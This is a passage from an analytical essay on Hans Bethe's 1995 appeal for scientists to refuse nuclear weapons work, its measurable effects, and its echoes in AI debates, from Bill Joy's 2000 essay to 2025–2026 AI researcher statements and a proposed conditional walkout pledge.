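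It is harder to say whether Bethe's appeals covered modified weapons. The B61-11, which entered service in 1997, the year of Bethe's letter, was an existing bomb in a hardened case that let it penetrate the ground before exploding. The W76-2, a low-yield version of a submarine missile warhead, followed in about 2020. Both gave the military a new capability without needing a nuclear test. They seem to fall under "improving" in the 1995 appeal, but it is less clear that they count as "new types of nuclear weapons", the phrase Bethe mostly used in 1997.

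### Arsenals and staffing since 1995

No one appears to have counted the scientists who left or turned down weapons work because of the appeal. The size of the world's arsenals is a poor substitute for such a count, because scientists who refuse to make new warheads do not remove existing ones. The total had also already fallen by more than a third when Bethe wrote, from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986, mostly because the Cold War had ended. In 1991 President Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons and President Gorbachev reciprocated, and the two countries then agreed to reduce their long-range weapons.

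By January 2025 the total was about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. These are its estimates for each country, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement:

| Country | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 |
| United States | 5,177 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 |

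The number of weapons is still far above what Bethe thought necessary. In June 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Specter Haunts Us Still* reported his suggestion that the United States and Russia could cut to as few as 100 weapons each, and perhaps someday to none, although in 1995 he had ruled out eliminating them entirely.

New weapons are more relevant to the appeal than old ones, but an effect on them is also hard to find. The United States had stopped producing new warheads several years before 1995, as budgets fell and the Soviet threat receded. Work continued elsewhere. France tested until January 1996 and China until that July. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea in 2006. China's arsenal has more than doubled since the appeal. If any scientists in these countries refused to take part, too few did so to stop the work.

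Recruitment figures could in principle show an effect of Bethe's appeal that warhead numbers miss. Congress was worried about the supply of skilled people and set up a commission under Henry Chiles, a retired admiral, which reported in 1999. It found an ageing workforce and a tight market for technical talent, and it urged the laboratories to plan their hiring better. Software companies were paying well at the time, and a laboratory that no longer tested weapons had less to offer an ambitious physicist. These causes would have made recruitment difficult even if no one had moral objections. Finding out how many people refused on moral grounds would have required asking those who turned the laboratories down. Hiring later recovered, and Los Alamos took on thousands of people in the early 2020s as it prepared to make plutonium bomb cores in quantity again.

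### How refusal could work

In the same year as Bethe's appeal, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a strong argument that refusal could matter. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. From interviews with weapons designers, they concluded that much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Computer models of a nuclear explosion are approximate, so designers need judgement to know when to trust them. New designers acquired this judgement over years, by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. If design stopped for long enough, the people who had the skill would retire and die without passing it on, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft even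 if it still had the documents.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also used the history of other countries' bombs as evidence for tacit knowledge. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and still took four years after the war to test its first bomb. These delays are only partial evidence, because both countries also had to build reactors and plants to produce plutonium.

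A later episode supports the argument better. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for an old warhead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers recreated the process, but at first the product did not work properly. They eventually found that an impurity had helped the original material work, which the original workers had not known. The missing skill was in manufacturing, though, and Bethe had addressed his appeal only to scientists.

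However, an experiment in the 1960s suggests that the loss of tacit knowledge would be a bigger obstacle to building advanced warheads than to building a crude bomb. Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, though they never had to build it.

The tacit knowledge argument is awkward for Bethe. If weapons skill dies out when nobody practises it, then stewardship, which he supported, helps to keep it alive. The laboratories also cannot consistently claim both that designers are so hard to replace that the country needs an expensive programme to retain them and that a designer's refusal to work makes no difference.

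Bethe had once raised the replaceability objection himself. In their obituary of him, Garwin and von Hippel quote his explanation for working on the hydrogen bomb: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would." He added that by staying around Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament.

The objection is usually a matter of degree, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally productive scientists and 10 of them refuse to work on weapons. The laboratory replaces 8 of the 10, each with someone 20% less productive. The 90 who stayed produce 90 units of work and the replacements produce 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, for a total of 96.4. Output falls by 3.6%, although 10% of the staff refused. In general, if a share *r* of the staff refuses, the laboratory replaces a share *p* of them, and each replacement does a fraction *q* of the work of the person who left, the loss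 is *r*(1 − *pq*).

A loss of 3.6% would stretch a ten-year project by about four and a half months. That delay could be trivial, or it could be long enough for a new government to cancel the project.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes all scientists are interchangeable. If only five people can do an essential step and two of them refuse, that step slows by 40%, which may delay everything that depends on it. The calculation could also overstate the effect of refusals, since a laboratory with more people than it needs may lose nothing. It leaves out the time experienced staff spend training replacements and the effect on a laboratory's culture when the people with the strongest doubts leave. Bethe's hope of being a force for disarmament from the inside was an argument for staying, and his later work on the test ban shows that insiders can sometimes have such influence.

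It also leaves out the effect of refusal on public opinion. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge not to seek or accept money from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme for missile defences in space. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, according to Gronlund, a co-author of the 1986 report on the boycott. Many of them would probably never have worked on missile defence, so the programme may have lost few researchers. But its office had wanted university researchers partly to help sell the programme to Congress, and the press and the public learned from the boycott that thousands of scientists thought it unworkable. Gronlund credits expert opposition with weakening the programme politically before Clinton cancelled it in 1993. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so it is hard to say how much the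 scientists' refusal contributed.

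## Use of the appeal in arguments about AI research

The clearest use of Bethe's appeal in an argument about AI appears in Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could lead to human extinction.

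### Bill Joy's essay

Joy feared these technologies mainly because their products, such as robots and engineered organisms, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He considered any defensive shield at least as dangerous as the threat, so he proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would have exposed Americans to new threats.

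Bill Joy cites Bethe late in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", where he discusses how to verify that laboratories had stopped work on dangerous technologies. Joy wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. This was a poor model, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Joy added that scientists and engineers would need a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". He wrote that this would answer Bethe's call.

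Rotblat, whom Joy does not mention, had proposed an oath and whistle-blowing in his Nobel lecture, but Bethe had asked for neither. In *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, Bethe wrote of "further nuclear weapons" and gave chemical and biological weapons as examples of other weapons of mass destruction. Joy left out "further" and the examples when he quoted the appeal. The first omission makes the call plainly cover improvements to existing warheads, which the original leaves unclear, and the second makes it easier to apply to robots and nanotechnology.

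Joy mainly extended the appeal from weapons to technologies that might become weapons or get out of control. Bethe's letter gives only limited support for this. A scientist could use Bethe's reasoning to refuse to build a robot weapon, but Joy also worried about ordinary commercial research that nobody intended to produce weapons.

He was an engineer who worked on making software more reliable. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous. He could imagine such a day, he wrote, but he did not promise to stop.

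### Replies to Joy

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that an oath would fail. He expected many scientists to decline it because they did not share Joy's forecasts. Many governments would not let their scientists keep it, since advances in computing matter to national defence. Private industry would tempt the rest with large rewards. Even a scientist determined to comply would struggle to predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

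AI differs most from nuclear weapons on the last objection. A physicist who designs a warhead knows what it is for, but someone who finds a better way to train a neural network may not know how later systems will use it. The objection about governments applies to both fields, as Kapitsa's house arrest shows.

McGinnis also wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage", which would make any agreement almost impossible to verify. This is no longer true of the most capable models, which companies train in enormous data centres. A few laboratories lead the field, so an agreement among their staff is conceivable.

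Brown and Duguid (2001) made a different criticism in *Don't Count Society Out*, arguing that Joy had extrapolated from the technology alone and overlooked the social forces that slow or redirect it. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and consumers turned against it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops.

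They suggested that individual refusal by scientists seemed "weak in comparison to the threat", and they wanted new institutions like those that countries had created for atomic energy. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports them, since the effects of the test ban and of Congress's refusal to fund a new warhead are easier to identify than those of Bethe's appeal. Their reassurance about AI now looks mistaken, because they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and learning of a five-year-old. The case for institutions does not depend on that judgment, and is stronger if that judgment was wrong.

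Both replies make Joy sound more reliant on individual conscience than he was. McGinnis called the oath Joy's "principal idea" for carrying out relinquishment, but he wanted it to support a system of verification. Joy had also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the new technologies as an extension of its work with Pugwash.

### What signers of AI statements promise

Joy's essay seems to be the only prominent argument about AI that cites the appeal, though less prominent ones may also cite it. The AI statements and pledges below resemble Bethe's appeal in some ways, but none appears to name him, and the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them.

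Other sciences have served as models too. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter against autonomous weapons. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes the letter's comparison of AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom "have no interest in building" weapons. The letter also said that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials and would therefore become cheap and common.

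In 2018 the institute published a pledge whose signers, including thousands of individuals and a number of companies, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. This personal commitment went further than the endorsements of Bethe's letter, but most signers probably gave up little by making it, since relatively few AI researchers build weapons.

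The best-known statement of October 2025 was broader, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. On either reading, signers could keep working on advanced AI until the prohibition came.

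More than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

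| Statement | Signers | Request to others | Signers' own promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe's appeal, 1995 | Mostly Manhattan Project veterans | Scientists should stop work on further nuclear weapons | None |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | AI researchers and companies | Governments should adopt laws against these weapons | To take no part in making or using them |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientists, public figures and others | A prohibition until experts and the public are satisfied | None |
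| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Over 1,200 laboratory staff | The US government should help build the means to slow down | None |
| Conditional pledge, 2026 | Proposal only | None | A temporary walkout if enough others sign |

The closest recent parallel to Bethe's letter came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He said that "neither company is acting responsibly", and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he left rather than contribute to the race between them. The Pioneer's *AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also urged researchers at the laboratories to reconsider their part in the race and not simply accept that "it's happening anyway". Like Bethe, he appealed to colleagues as well as governments, but Coxon had just given up his job.

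Two of those colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said but stayed at Anthropic. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His decision to stay may be consistent with these views. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe, and a person may refuse the first kind of work and still do the second.

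Other researchers had resigned over safety before Coxon, but no joint pledge by laboratory staff to refuse work seems to have taken effect in 2025 or 2026. Company promises have also proved easy to withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Korea Times, 2026).

### The conditional pledge

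A scientist who followed Bethe's appeal had no assurance that anyone else would. A proposal posted online in 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, tries to solve this problem. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees at each leading laboratory had signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists the laboratories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

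The organisers would first ask employees whether they would accept any version of the pledge. They would then build a secure website where signers gave their real names and proved where they worked. The site would show how many people had signed at each laboratory without naming the laboratories, and would publish the signers' names only if the pledge took effect. The signers could then take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

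The pledge takes effect only when every laboratory has at least *N* signers. Suppose that *N* is 100 and *K* is 3, and that six of the seven laboratories have 400, 300, 250, 180, 150 and 120 signers, while the seventh has 90. Nobody has to stop work, even though 1,490 people have signed, more than twice the required 700. If ten more people sign at the seventh laboratory, all 1,500 must stop for three months.

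The rule protects signers from acting alone, but it also lets the least willing laboratory block everyone else. A higher *N* would make the walkout more effective but less likely. A fixed number is a crude measure, because 100 people may be a large share of one laboratory's research staff and a small share of another's. A percentage would treat laboratories more equally, though the organisers would need reliable staff figures.

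According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not. Bethe gave a similar reason for joining the hydrogen bomb project in 1951. The pledge addresses Bessent's objection by requiring signatures at Alibaba and DeepSeek, but researchers there may face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. The proposal raises the question of whether a version without their signatures would be worthwhile. That version would be easier to trigger but open to the same objection.

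Signers could also lose their jobs, income and reputation. Employees of American laboratories on H-1B work visas would have 60 days after losing their jobs to find a new sponsor. Some researchers think their own work is harmless or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks, and others may doubt a walkout would achieve anything. The organisers would also have to verify each signer's employer without alerting that employer, and according to the proposal itself, there may be no risk-free way to do this.

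The pledge may be weak. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and the public count would warn them when the pledge was about to take effect, so some might sign while the threshold was far off and withdraw as it came closer. Nobody could force the remaining signers to walk out, though publishing their names would put pressure on them.

According to the proposal, the pledge could be useful even if it failed. If few researchers signed, governments would have evidence that they could not leave the industry to regulate itself. But a government could just as easily conclude that researchers were not very worried. The planned survey would help show which conclusion was right, because it would ask people why they would not sign.

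The proposal does not mention Bethe. It was inspired partly by the moratorium on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Scientists who had pioneered this research agreed to stop because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Their decision was easier than the one AI researchers would face, since nobody had yet created a mirror organism and no large industry depended on doing so.

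### Differences between nuclear and AI refusal

Bethe asked scientists to stop making specific weapons, which left physicists free to study stars or design power reactors. Joy recognised that his own case was harder. He wrote that the commercial and military uses of nuclear technology had been "reasonably separable", while those of the newer technologies were not.

The AI pledges deal with this problem differently. The 2018 pledge names a type of weapon, so a signer can usually tell whether a project breaks it, but it does not cover most AI research. The conditional pledge covers any work that advances AI capabilities and exempts safety research, but the two are hard to separate. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make them follow people's wishes, and it also helped make them successful products. A signer who did such work during the walkout might strengthen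 the models that the pledge was meant to hold back.

The people who refuse are also in different positions. The veterans whom the Federation of American Scientists recruited had great authority and little to lose. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 at 75, is the nearest AI equivalent. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" know the current systems better and could do more to slow their development, but many depend on the industry for their income. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This gave employees with shares a strong reason to stay, which is the temptation McGinnis described.

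Senior executives are an exception, because they can stop their company's work as well as refuse to do it themselves. Amodei could have promised that Anthropic would pause under stated conditions. Instead, he and other signers asked the government for help. That is understandable if a company that stops alone would only fall behind, but it commits them to much less than Bethe asked of weapons scientists.

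The US government paid for nearly all American nuclear weapons work, so Bethe could ask President Clinton to end the funding for new designs. Competing companies build AI, and a researcher who leaves one can be replaced or join another. Departures can even create a competitor. Anthropic began when OpenAI employees left over safety concerns, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman note in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

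In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google responded by letting the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work. Requiring signatures at every laboratory is meant to prevent one from taking over work that another has refused, although it would not stop a company outside the group from catching up.

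### Automation and the leverage of researchers

A walkout would in one respect be more disruptive than ordinary resignations. The earlier calculation of replaceability was based on the assumption that a laboratory could hire substitutes, but few companies could recruit and train hundreds of specialists during a three-month absence. They could, however, give more of the work to AI.

Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". According to Nolan, Anthropic had said in June that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Neither claim means that a laboratory can do without its researchers, since an intern normally needs supervision and someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running and judge the results.

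The effect of automation on a walkout depends on how much supervision the AI needs. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research work and 20% of the researchers leave. If the AI can continue without them, the laboratory loses 20% of the human half, or 10% of its output. If each researcher's AI agents stop when that researcher leaves, the loss is 20%, the same as without automation. The remaining researchers could probably take over some of the agents, which would put the loss between 10% and 20%.

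Automation could also give a few people more leverage. If AI speeds up every part of the work except one that still needs human experts, the whole project may have to wait for them, so their refusal would matter more. They would lose this leverage once AI could do their part too.

A commenter on the conditional pledge raised the possibility that progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would do little even without automation. The proposer replied that laboratories were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that the window for researchers to have a major impact "may be closing".

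The growing ability of AI to do research is one of the dangers that led laboratory staff to sign "Pacing the Frontier", and it may persuade more of them to consider refusing the work. The same ability makes their labour easier to replace, so a pledge that takes several years to gather enough signatures may come into force after the signatories have lost most of their leverage.
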